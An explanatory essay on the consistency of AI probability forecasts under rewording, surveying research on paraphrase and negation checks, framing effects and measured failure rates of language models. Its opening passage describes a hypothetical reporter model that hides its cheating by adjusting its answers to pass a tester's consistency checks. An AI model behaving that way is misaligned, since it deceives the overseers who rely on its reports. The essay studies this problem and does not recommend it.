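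Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a reporter learns to look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that a person would find suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove them. Choosing the right adjustments requires information about where human expectations differ from the predictor's. Running the full predictor many times would take too much computation, but the reporter could use a model of intermediate size. In their example, this model is twice as large as the human's, while the predictor is a trillion times as large as the human's. Cheating could then take less computation than honest translation, and training that favours less computation would select for it.

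One weakness of this argument is that an intermediate model that small might miss much of what the predictor understands, and a tester who found cases it missed could expose the reporter. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive and think that some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage. They also reject any method that could fail in a conceivable case, however unlikely, so the counterexample isn't evidence that real forecasters behave this way.

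Their general reason for expecting a way to cheat applies more directly to forecasting. If there were no way to cheat, consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But people choose between consistent accounts on other grounds, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. The pessimistic and optimistic tram forecasters are both consistent, and only evidence about trams can decide between them.

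Researchers ran into a related problem when they used consistency to look for knowledge inside language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a method that searches a model's internal activity for a feature that represents truth. The feature's values for a statement and its negation should sum to one, and they should not both be 0.5. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can meet both conditions. For example, a feature could mark "yes" as true whenever a question mentions a tram and "no" as true whenever it does not. Its values would always sum to one and never be 0.5. In their experiments, such methods sometimes found another prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge.

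### Choosing the question

Even an unslanted forecaster leaves the choice of question to the asker. Suppose that a coherent forecaster gives these answers about Eastmere:

| Event | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ribbon-cutting by 30 June | 66% |
| First paying passenger by 30 June | 58% |
| First paying passenger by 30 September | 71% |
| Full daily timetable by 30 June | 35% |

The department can publish 71% and the residents' group 35%, and both figures may be exactly right because they are forecasts of different events. They differ by 36 points, three times the 12-point wording gap in the earlier example. Equivalence checks don't apply here, and the consequence check requires some of these answers to differ in this direction.

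Scott Alexander's question about halving the rate of colds by 2040 could also have been worded in different ways. After answering it, FutureSearch suggested asking about a softer threshold, such as a 25% reduction by 2035. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that an asker also has to specify whether the halving applies to the total number of colds or to the number of people who catch one in a year. A charity raising money to fight colds would have reason to prefer the version that gave the highest figure.

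A conditional question can hide this kind of choice. Alexander imagines advising the Democrats on whether to nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president, and asking a forecaster for the party's chance of winning "conditional on" each nomination. The forecaster might reason that the party would be more likely to nominate a socialist during an economic crisis, and that voters would blame a crisis on the Republicans. It could then give 90% for Ocasio-Cortez and 50% for Newsom, even if Newsom would be the stronger candidate in any given situation.

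These invented numbers produce Alexander's two figures:

| | Newsom | Ocasio-Cortez |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis, given the nomination | 10% | 96% |
| Chance of winning in a crisis | 95% | 92% |
| Chance of winning without a crisis | 45% | 42% |
| Chance of winning, with the nomination as evidence | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of winning, with the nomination as a cause | 55% | 52% |

If we treat the nomination as evidence, the probability of a crisis becomes 96%, and Ocasio-Cortez's figure is 0.96 × 92% + 0.04 × 42%, or 90%. If we treat it as a cause, the party's choice can't affect whether there is a crisis, so the probability of one is 20% in either case and her figure is 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 42%, or 52%. Someone who supports Ocasio-Cortez can quote the evidential figures and someone who supports Newsom the causal ones, and both sets come from the same coherent probabilities.

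The ten checks handle this ambiguity poorly. If these are the only two candidates, the numbers imply about a 12% chance that the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez. The average of the two win probabilities, weighted by each candidate's chance of nomination, is then about 55% on either reading, so both readings pass the expected-evidence check. The Cond check separates them because it compares the conditional forecast with the probability that Ocasio-Cortez is nominated and wins. But it would count the causal answer as an error, and a party choosing a nominee needs the causal answer.

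After Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft, the company added explicitly causal conditional forecasts. Current models can handle the distinction when a prompt makes it clear. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models a small set of problems with tables of counts and asked for the probability of an outcome if someone imposed a treatment. Their answers almost always matched the result of a causal calculation based on their other answers. An asker can therefore remove the ambiguity by stating whether they want the causal reading, and a reader can look for that statement.

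### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

The main reply to this view is that coherent forecasters could be slanted but in practice tend to be more accurate. Arithmetic guarantees a small part of this advantage. If a forecaster gives a 58% chance that a tram will carry a passenger by June and a 47% chance that none will, lowering both answers by 2.5 points makes them sum to one. It also reduces the total Brier score on the two questions by 0.00125, whether or not anyone rides. A slant has a much larger effect. If the evidence supports 50%, the optimistic forecaster's 70% adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score on one question, and its answers contain no inconsistency to repair.

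The stronger evidence comes from comparing models. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on 2024 language models, all since superseded, and compared their consistency violations with their Brier scores. They used one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another from news articles. They measured violations with the arbitrage metric and a frequentist metric, which measures how many standard deviations the forecasts are from those of a consistent forecaster that samples possible futures. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

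| Check and metric | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, frequentist | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| All ten, arbitrage | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Cond, arbitrage | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase, arbitrage | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation, arbitrage | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The combined results support the reply, but the paraphrase and negation checks, which bear most directly on wording, are much less reliable indicators of accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters with larger negation violations tended to be slightly more accurate. A department that advertised its forecaster's negation score would tell readers little about the forecaster's accuracy.

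Andrews and Sarkar found a much stronger relationship in their stock-return forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while their average arbitrage profit varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence but only 32 in Brier score. Random error in the scores would usually weaken a correlation, so the relationship is probably real. But several models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, and training on the actual returns would make a model's forecasts both more accurate and more coherent.

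General ability could produce the same pattern, because a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and report that error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also correlate with Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency predicts Brier scores somewhat better than MMLU does, but the two probably overlap. If consistency and MMLU errors were correlated at 0.8, controlling for MMLU would reduce the 0.62 in the table to 0.36. Paleka and colleagues also found that adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate, which suggests that consistency is mostly a sign of ability and not a cause of accuracy.

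Potash's experiment avoids much of this problem by comparing answers within each model. The models read short records, such as a news source's history of correct and incorrect reports, and estimated the probability of a claim. They also estimated the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. These answers should satisfy the law of total probability, and Potash could compare them with exact correct values. In all seven models, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

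Part of that relationship is unavoidable. If a direct answer and a calculated one disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a large disagreement implies a large error somewhere. Agreement gives no such guarantee. On problems where the two routes nearly agreed, the models' direct answers still missed the correct value by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. (Some of that error came from problems that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, which a model can interpret in more than one reasonable way.)

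*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured how much error can remain when answers agree. The study used 1,000 small artificial worlds in which the stated counts and evidence determine the exact probability of every event. In one, a decision service called Jev gave an event 84% when asked directly and 97% when asked to divide the probability between two options. The answers are 13 points apart, so their average error must be at least 6.5 points. The correct value was 69.4%, so the average error was about 21 points. Across the four systems tested, disagreement between the two formats revealed only 11% to 52% of the average error. Both answers shared the rest, so a paraphrase check would miss it.

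Chen and Li also found that the more accurate system could be less coherent. A small model called Kev was more accurate overall than Jev when both spread probability across all the possible categories. Kev's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have summed to one, but they were off by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for Jev. The accuracy and negation results came from different question formats, so Kev may simply have handled one format much better than the other. Even so, anyone choosing between them by the negation check would have picked Jev, which had the larger average error on the full list of categories.

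These results make coherence a useful way to identify poor forecasters. The least coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's study, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.20. The correct probabilities must themselves be coherent, so on average at least one of its answers in each set was off by 20 points or more. For the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, the same reasoning gives a minimum error of only 0.2 points. Its real errors could be far larger, and the coherence score does not measure their direction.

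### A slant on a few questions

High average accuracy doesn't rule out a slant either. Suppose a forecaster is 20 percentage points too high on one question in every hundred and unslanted on the rest. Its average expected Brier score rises by 0.04/100, or 0.0004. For a forecaster as accurate as the superforecasters on ForecastBench, that would lower its index score by about 0.06 points, too little to notice in a ranking.

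A tester could find the slant by grouping the right questions. If a forecaster says 70% on questions where the true chance is 50%, the difference would typically reach two standard errors after about 25 independent questions had resolved. But the tester would have to know which group to examine, and Eastmere is opening only one tram line. Some questions also resolve too late to help. Alexander points out that AI forecasters have much less of a record on long-term or truly strange events than on elections and wars. FutureSearch and Preseen gave 1% and 2.2% to a US–China treaty that would slow down AI and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. Alexander was not persuaded, partly because the question was so unlike those on which forecasters have proved themselves.

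Alexander thinks a slant could come from biased training data, a company's own preferences or a government that requires it. He suggests letting AI forecasters bet against one another in prediction markets, where the slanted ones would lose money. That would work best on questions that resolve soon and attract enough bets.

An asker who knows how a forecaster is slanted can exploit the slant by choosing what to ask about, even if rewording a question never changes the forecast. If a committed forecaster is too optimistic about construction deadlines but accurate about costs, the transport department can ask about the deadline and not the budget. Fixing and publishing the forecaster in advance could even make this easier, because the department would have time to compare the forecaster's past forecasts with the outcomes before deciding what to ask.

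## The case that a change of wording can be evidence

A third view holds that when a forecast changes with the wording of the question, the change can be a correct response to information, whereas the optimistic and sceptical views both treat it as a fault in the forecaster. When the residents' group asks whether "the long-delayed Eastmere tram" will "finally" carry a paying passenger, the wording does more than identify the event. It includes the fact that the tram has already been delayed, which may be new to the forecaster. The choice of "finally" is also evidence. People who expect more delays probably use that word more often than people who don't, so a forecaster with little other information has a reason to lower its answer.

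### What a chosen frame reveals

The argument comes from psychologists who doubted that framing effects prove people irrational. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. On this account, responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only if they are information equivalent.

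Logical equivalence may look sufficient, because nothing follows from "the cup is half full" that doesn't also follow from "the cup is half empty". But a listener usually knows about the cup only because a speaker mentioned it. As Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, "the speaker said half full" and "the speaker said half empty" are different facts, and different things can follow from them. Suppose speakers choose description A more often when some condition C holds than when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, hearing A multiplies the odds of C by

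P(speaker chooses A, given C) / P(speaker chooses A, given not C).

This ratio is greater than 1, so a rational listener who hears A becomes more confident of C.

Their experiments suggest that speakers do choose this way. In one, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so the results were often unexpected. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported how many rolls were black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to name the colour that had come up more often than the die led them to expect.

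Listeners respond to this habit. In another experiment, participants had one full glass of water and one empty glass. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to pick the glass that had started full. Requests for quarter-full and three-quarters-full cups produced the same pattern, and follow-up questionnaires indicated that participants didn't know what the experiment was about.

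McKenzie and Nelson reported both parts of this pattern in 2003, using written scenarios about cups and medical treatments. Participants were more likely to describe a treatment by its mortality rate when that rate was higher than usual, and readers could infer the usual rate from the description. A patient who hears "20% mortality" instead of "80% survival" therefore has some reason to suspect that the treatment is worse than average.

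A speaker's choice of words can also reveal which option they prefer. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, with both the lives saved and the lives lost, and asked which programme they preferred. They then had to describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

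If framing effects come from inferences like these, people who are better at inferring implied meanings should show larger effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in two experiments with 1,593 people. They used statements that compare one group's mathematical ability with another's, which imply that the second group is the standard. The wording was more likely to affect the judgment of participants who were better at inferring implied meanings from such sentences. By the same logic, a language model could become more sensitive to wording as it gets better at understanding people.

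The evidence is strongest for descriptions of a single quantity, such as a survival rate. *Framing Effects*, a short survey by Sher and McKenzie, leaves open whether the reversal in the disease problem can be defended in the same way. None of these experiments tested whether the wording of a forecasting question predicts how it resolves. Li, Li and Cong's models did better than a constant forecast when given only the text of each question, but that text also named the event, which probably accounts for most of the advantage.

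### Two correct answers that total 110%

Suppose a forecaster knows only that half of a city's building projects succeed, where "fail" simply means "not succeed". Suppose also that askers know slightly more than the forecaster and tend to mention the outcome they expect. They ask "Will it succeed?" about 55% of the projects that will succeed and 45% of those that will fail. They ask "Will it fail?" about the rest. In 1,000 questions, the numbers would be:

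| Question | Project succeeds | Project fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will it succeed?" | 275 | 225 | 500 |
| "Will it fail?" | 225 | 275 | 500 |

The correct answer is 275/500, or 55%, when someone asks "Will it succeed?" and also 55% when someone asks "Will it fail?" The answers total 110%, so the forecaster fails the negation check. Its arbitrage metric is 0.01005, just above Paleka and colleagues' limit of 0.01, and a trader could guarantee a profit of 5 cents per dollar staked.

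Yet each answer is a correct update on the evidence the forecaster had at the time. The forecaster is also more accurate than one that ignores the wording and always answers 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2475 compared with 0.25. De Finetti's theorem still holds, because it applies to probabilities based on the same evidence. The forecaster's probabilities for success and failure sum to 100% after either question: 55% and 45% after "Will it succeed?", and 45% and 55% after "Will it fail?"

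The trader makes money by asking the question in both forms. If the trader always does this, neither wording carries information about the project, but the forecaster sees one question at a time and answers each as if it were an ordinary question. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) compares laboratory framing effects to a visual illusion in which two identical tabletops look different because the eye relies on depth cues that usually work. A paraphrase check may be artificial in the same way. If a program generates the wordings, they carry none of the information that an asker's choice would, so a forecaster that fails the check won't necessarily do badly on questions from real askers.

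The defence depends on how askers behave, which a tester can check. A 55% answer beats a 50% answer on the Brier score only if more than 52.5% of such questions resolve Yes. If the wording carries no information, answering 55% worsens the expected score from 0.25 to 0.2525, a loss equal to the gain in the example.

The direction of the update isn't obvious either. Sher and McKenzie describe research on a different habit, phrasing hypotheses in terms of rare events. In one study of a possible link between genotype and personality, most participants judged the combination of traits mentioned in the hypothesis to be the stronger support for it. Others, given a logically equivalent hypothesis that mentioned the opposite traits, chose the opposite combination. Their choices make sense if the mentioned traits are rare, because two rare traits seldom occur together by chance. If askers also tend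 to mention the rarer outcome, "Will it fail?" is weak evidence of success. The forecaster in the example should then answer 45% to both questions, for a total of 90%.

When participants already knew which traits were rare, the framing effect almost disappeared. A forecaster that has researched the Eastmere tram should likewise learn little from "finally", because it will have read about the earlier delays. The word can still be evidence if the asker knows something the forecaster did not find, which is plausible for a transport department but less so for a paraphrasing program.

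McKenzie and colleagues also argue that a person may have no exact preference for the wording to distort. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a precise price in mind, so neither $12 nor $18 would be a mistake. A forecaster's evidence may similarly support only a range, such as 50% to 60%. Answering 52% to one wording and 58% to another would then be reasonable, but the asker could still pick the forecast by picking the wording. The forecaster could prevent this by always reporting the middle of the range.

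### Paraphrases that are not quite equivalent

Some gaps between answers to differently worded questions arise because the tester has wrongly treated the questions as equivalent. If two questions have probability d of resolving differently, a coherent forecaster's answers to them can differ by at most d, because every other outcome counts equally towards both. This could account for the 12-point gap between the original tram question and the loaded paraphrase only if there were at least a 12% chance that one resolves Yes and the other No. The word "finally" does not create that chance if the resolution criteria are the same.

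An ambiguous term can justify a smaller gap between forecasts. In the earlier Eastmere example, the forecaster gave 66% for a ribbon-cutting by 30 June and 58% for carrying a paying passenger by then. If it thinks "open" is equally likely to mean either, it should answer 62% to "Will the tram open by 30 June?" The 4-point difference from the passenger question comes from reading the words carefully, and clear resolution criteria would remove it.

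An automated test can count a correct change in forecast as an error if the model that vets the paraphrases misses a difference that the forecaster notices. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, mostly use strict rules that only a real error can violate, although such rules catch fewer errors. For example, a forecast of the 100-metre world record should never get slower in later years. An equally strict paraphrase check would make only mechanical changes, such as replacing "on or before 30 June" with "before 1 July", and would attach the same resolution criteria to every version.

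Negation is easier to verify than paraphrase. Elkins and Chun (2026) prefer it for this reason in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a study of moral dilemmas. Different answers to two paraphrases prove nothing if the paraphrases have different reasonable readings. But even with their negated pairs, rejecting both statements can be consistent. A person who thinks a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment, but doesn't have to, can reject both "the hospital should override the refusal" and "the hospital should not override the refusal".

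Elkins and Chun tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, and the models almost never took that position. Human coders found only one explicit judgment of this kind among 198 labelled responses. Four small models appeared to endorse the proposed action 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". The agree-or-disagree format exaggerates the swing, because rejecting a prohibition isn't the same as endorsing the action. The answers could therefore be coherent, but the responses gave almost no sign that the models were reasoning that way.

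"Succeed" and "fail" can leave a similar gap. A tram that opens with half its stops may count as neither, in which case the two probabilities should total less than 100%. A total above 100%, such as 110%, is coherent only if both questions could resolve Yes, for example if one defines success as carrying passengers and the other defines failure as going over budget.

### Reasoners with limited computing time

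A forecaster may also answer two equivalent questions differently because it hasn't worked out that they are equivalent. "Will the tram carry a paying passenger within the first 181 days of 2027?" has the same deadline as the original question, but the forecaster has to count the days to know that. Other equivalences take far more work, and no program can recognise all of them, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of mathematical statements whether they are equivalent. It is unreasonable to demand perfect coherence from a forecaster that must answer in five minutes.

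Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 randomly generated chess positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game in such positions, yet it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Across their chess checks, giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so limited computation seems to explain some of the inconsistency. The information defence explains none of it, because nobody chose the board's orientation as a hint.

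The best-developed theory of how a limited reasoner should assign probabilities is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. In their model, a reasoner sets prices for mathematical statements each day, while another process gradually proves more of them. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces one.

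A computer can quickly generate some endless lists of paired statements in which each pair is provably equivalent. If a market's prices can't be exploited, the price difference within the pairs must shrink towards zero as such a list goes on, even if nobody has yet proved the individual equivalences. If the prices kept differing by 5 cents or more, a trader could repeatedly buy the cheaper statement and sell the more expensive one, and its profits would grow without limit. Each statement's price also settles over time, and the final prices form a coherent probability distribution.

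These guarantees hold only in the limit. The definition allows a trader to make a finite profit, so a logical inductor can make any finite number of large mistakes, and the theory gives no date by which they must stop. It therefore can't be used to work out how close two Eastmere forecasts should be in spring 2027. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. Andrews also notes that the theory is about logical statements, not the ordinary events in his own test.

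Logical induction therefore supports a modest version of the defence. A limited reasoner can give inconsistent forecasts for a while without being badly designed, but it should stop making the same kind of mistake once someone could profit from the pattern. Different forecasts for "on or before 30 June" and "before 1 July" are hard to excuse in a system that has answered thousands of questions with deadlines.

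### Coherence within a context and invariance across contexts

The context of a forecast is everything the forecaster has seen when it answers, including the wording of the question. Let P(A | w) be the probability it gives event A after seeing context w. Coherence within a context requires the probabilities based on one w to fit together:

P(A | w) + P(not A | w) = 1.

Invariance across contexts requires the probability of A to stay the same when only the wording changes:

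P(A | w₁) = P(A | w₂).

The forecaster in the 110% example meets the first requirement but not the second. Paleka and colleagues ask each question separately, so their paraphrase and negation checks compare answers from different contexts. A failed check shows that the answers vary with the wording, but not whether the forecaster was incoherent or was treating the wording as evidence. Andrews makes an exception for different roles, and the information defence extends it to different wordings. His proposed tests would count disagreements between wordings as violations.

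A tester can separate the two explanations by asking both forms of the question together. The forecaster then gives both answers in one context, and they must sum to 100% whatever it infers from the request. Even if it treats the order of the questions as a clue, the clue applies to both answers. (Consistency under joint questioning doesn't guarantee the same answers when someone asks only one form.)

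Another test is to choose the wording at random and tell the forecaster that it was random. Each wording is then equally likely whether the project succeeds or fails, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the forecaster in the example should answer 50% to either form. If it believes this and still answers 55% to both, the wording isn't evidence that justifies the difference.

People don't fully pass the closest human version of this test. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. When the speaker seemed less free to choose the frame, the framing effect weakened only in some cases. If inferences from the speaker's choice explained the whole effect, it should have weakened more reliably. Some of the effect may be plain error, although participants may also have kept treating the frame as a recommendation out of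 habit.

Steering by wording works when a forecaster's answers change with context. The Eastmere department needs only one answer from one favourable wording, so it doesn't matter that the forecaster would also give a matching probability for the opposite outcome. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent within every context and still give one side 55% and the other an implied 45% for the same outcome.

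A rational forecaster should allow for askers who are trying to steer it. In the 110% example, suppose half the askers choose their wording to steer the forecast, split evenly between wanting a high forecast and wanting a low one. The chance that someone asks "Will it succeed?" is then 52.5% for a project that will succeed and 47.5% for one that will fail, so the correct answer falls from 55% to 52.5%. If every asker did this, the wording would carry no information and the answer would be 50%.

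People make a similar adjustment. Ghasemi and colleagues found that framing effects consistently weakened when the speaker and listener had competing interests. Leong (2018) reported that speakers chose informative frames when cooperating with listeners, but when the two competed, the frames stopped being informative and listeners stopped drawing inferences from them.

This adjustment protects the forecaster's average accuracy but doesn't eliminate steering. If half the askers choose words for effect, the forecaster still gives success a 52.5% chance after one wording and 47.5% after the other. Those answers are right on average across askers, but the department can exploit them because it chooses its wording according to what it wants to publish, and the forecaster can't tell it apart from sincere askers who use the same words.

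An operator whose forecasts appear in public disputes therefore has a reason to require that forecasts stay the same when a question is reworded, even where rationality doesn't require it. In the original example, ignoring the wording would worsen the Brier score by 0.0025. The forecaster could still get some of the information in the wording from other evidence. If the department knows that the tram's safety certificate is on schedule, it can submit the inspection report, which the residents' group can read and dispute.

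## How inconsistent language model forecasters are

Since 2023, researchers have asked language models linked questions about future events and have mostly found inconsistent answers, so an operator who wants forecasts to stay the same under rewording can't yet rely on that. The reported failure rates depend on how large a mismatch each study counted: more than 20 percentage points in the 2023 test, about 10 points in a 2024 test, and any difference at all in the newest. A higher rate in a later study therefore doesn't mean that models got worse.

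### Failure rates in 2023 and 2024

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. For the negation check they paired 175 forecasting questions with their opposites, leaving out questions that would resolve before 2025 because the models might have seen the answers. For the paraphrase check they took 104 questions, had GPT-4 write three other wordings of each and removed faulty ones by hand. They asked every question at least three times and used the median answer.

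GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts for a question and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 52.6% of pairs, and its wording gap was above 20 points for 30.8% of questions. GPT-4 did much better, at 10.9% and 12.5%, but its wording gap still averaged 13 points, slightly more than the 12 points between the highest and lowest forecasts for the original Eastmere question.

In many of its worst negation failures, GPT-3.5-turbo overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question and then reported the probability of the original event. A forecaster that does this for an event it considers 90% likely gives 90% to both questions, for a total of 180% instead of 100%. GPT-4 didn't make these mistakes on the same questions, so its remaining failures came from judging the two versions differently.

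Some of the paraphrase failures may have been correct answers. One set of paraphrases asked whether a conflict between the United States and China would cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, but one version said "casualties", which often includes the wounded, so a careful forecaster should give it a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty paraphrases.

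In 2024, Paleka and colleagues set a stricter threshold of 0.01 on the arbitrage metric, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points when the answers are near 50%. The Eastmere answers of 58% and 46% fail this test but would have passed the earlier one.

Under this limit, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on 200 sets of questions from forecasting platforms. On 300 sets based on news articles, it failed 52% and 53%. Its average arbitrage metric on these checks was between 0.06 and 0.08. If two answers differ by d and are centered on 50%, the metric equals −log(1 − d²), so 0.07 corresponds to a gap of 26 percentage points. The typical gap was probably smaller, because a few large mismatches can raise the average a lot.

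GPT-4o failed 49% of negation checks and 37% of paraphrase checks on 300 sets of questions about events up to 2028. The questions differed from those given to o1-mini, so these rates don't show that GPT-4o was more consistent.

O1-mini and GPT-4o failed the consequence check less often than most other checks, partly because it requires only an inequality, which a wide range of answers satisfies. O1-mini failed it 27% of the time on the platform questions and 18% on the news questions, and GPT-4o failed it 7% of the time. The But check requires two parts to add up to the whole, and o1-mini failed it 60% to 63% of the time and GPT-4o 58%. An asker who adds up the answers to several questions may therefore have more room to steer the forecast than one who rewords a single question.

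Fluri and colleagues seem to have found the same with Bayes' rule, which GPT-4 failed in 58.8% of cases. But they took the square root of the mismatch before comparing it with 0.2, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points between two products of probabilities counted as a failure. That limit is much stricter than the 20 points they allowed for paraphrases, so the two failure rates are weak evidence of which check was harder for GPT-4.

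### Tests on newer models

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) provides the best comparison between two models on the same questions. It reran the ten checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen3-8B's average arbitrage metric was 0.030 for paraphrases and 0.043 for negations, compared with 0.014 and 0.033 for GPT-4o on the questions about events up to 2028. For answers on either side of 50%, these scores correspond to gaps of about 17 and 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 12 and 18 points for GPT-4o. At least on these two checks, Qwen3-8B was less consistent than GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024.

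*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reaches a more favourable conclusion, reporting that for most models both robustness to prompt changes and logical consistency "appear already reliable and largely mature". However, it measures robustness by whether calibration stays stable, and calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. If half of a city's building projects succeed, a forecaster that always answers 50% is well calibrated. So is one that correctly sorts the projects into a 40% group and a 60% group, although the two forecasters disagree by 10 points on every project. Calibration can therefore stay stable even if rewording a question changes each forecast considerably. The study also found that most models understand which markets are mutually exclusive or nested, but this does not show that they give those markets consistent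 probabilities when asked about each separately.

The largest test of current models is by Andrews and Sarkar, published in September 2026. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025 and gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked for the probability that it would fall within each combination of one, two or three ranges. That makes 14 events, such as a return in the lowest range, a return outside it, or a return in either of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user.

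The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, at 0.199. For a single negation pair, those profits correspond to missing a total of 100% by 0.4 points and by 40 points. The other 13 models, including the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, fell between these extremes. Greater general ability evidently didn't guarantee greater coherence, since the most coherent model was also one of the older ones. (The test used each provider's default reasoning settings, and some models might do better with more time to think.)

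Even the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was sometimes noticeably incoherent. Its arbitrage profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, 0.005 on 15 and 0.01 on 6. The models reported four decimal places, so rounding can account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

The model's answers were less consistent when the questions linked several stocks or several days. Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks at once and added 16 questions about joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. The joint questions raised the arbitrage profit by an average of 0.0024, more than the model's entire score in the basic test. Some increase is unavoidable when questions are added, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four joint questions. In the linked sets, the joint questions covered every way the first stock could land in one particular range,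 so to be consistent their answers had to add up to the answer for that range. In the dispersed sets, the joint questions were spread over different ranges and had no such total to match. The arbitrage profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

These results probably overstate the coherence of forecasters that people use for public questions. The basic test contained only numbers. GPT-OSS-120B became slightly less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar named the company, and much less coherent when they added a news headline. A forecaster working on the Eastmere tram would read a lot of news. However, stock returns are an unusual subject, and the test didn't include the kind of paraphrases a transport department might write.

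### Events or descriptions

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), a smaller study published that October, comes closer to that kind of question. Filbry, Melo and Gal asked whether a model assigns probabilities to events or only to descriptions of them. They took questions on politics, business and technology from ForecastBench and wrote ten pairs of paraphrases, ten pairs of opposites and ten series of six thresholds. They put each question to three models, using a separate chat each time, and counted any mismatch as a failure. More than half of the cases failed for almost every combination of model and check.

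The table gives some of the failures they published, with the answer to the first version before the answer to the second.

| First version | Second version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | Death toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% | 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | China does not | 35%, 88% | 15%, 80% | 20%, 90% |
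| Courts block limits on postal ballots before the 2028 US election | Courts strike the limits down | 30%, 35% | 60%, 70% | 70%, 60% |

The first row shows most clearly how a probability can depend on the way an event is described. A death toll of at least 1,000 is the same as one of four figures or more, and neither version uses loaded language. Gemini's answer still more than tripled, while the other two models' answers halved. All three models would fail Paleka and colleagues' limit but pass the 20-point limit from 2023.

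In the second row, the models gave a low probability to one version of the question and a high one to the other, so the word "not" clearly affected their forecasts, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo's. But the two probabilities add up to 123%, 95% and 110% instead of 100%.

The third row isn't a fair paraphrase. A court can block a rule temporarily without ever striking it down, so a coherent forecaster could give the first version a higher probability, as Qwen did. Gemini and Gemma gave the higher probability to striking down, the narrower event, so their answers are hard to defend even allowing for the difference in meaning. Some pairs of opposites have a similar flaw. One paired the question of whether Elon Musk would "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive with whether he would still hold the post on 1 January 2027. If Musk resigned, both answers would be No, so the probabilities should total less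 than 100%.

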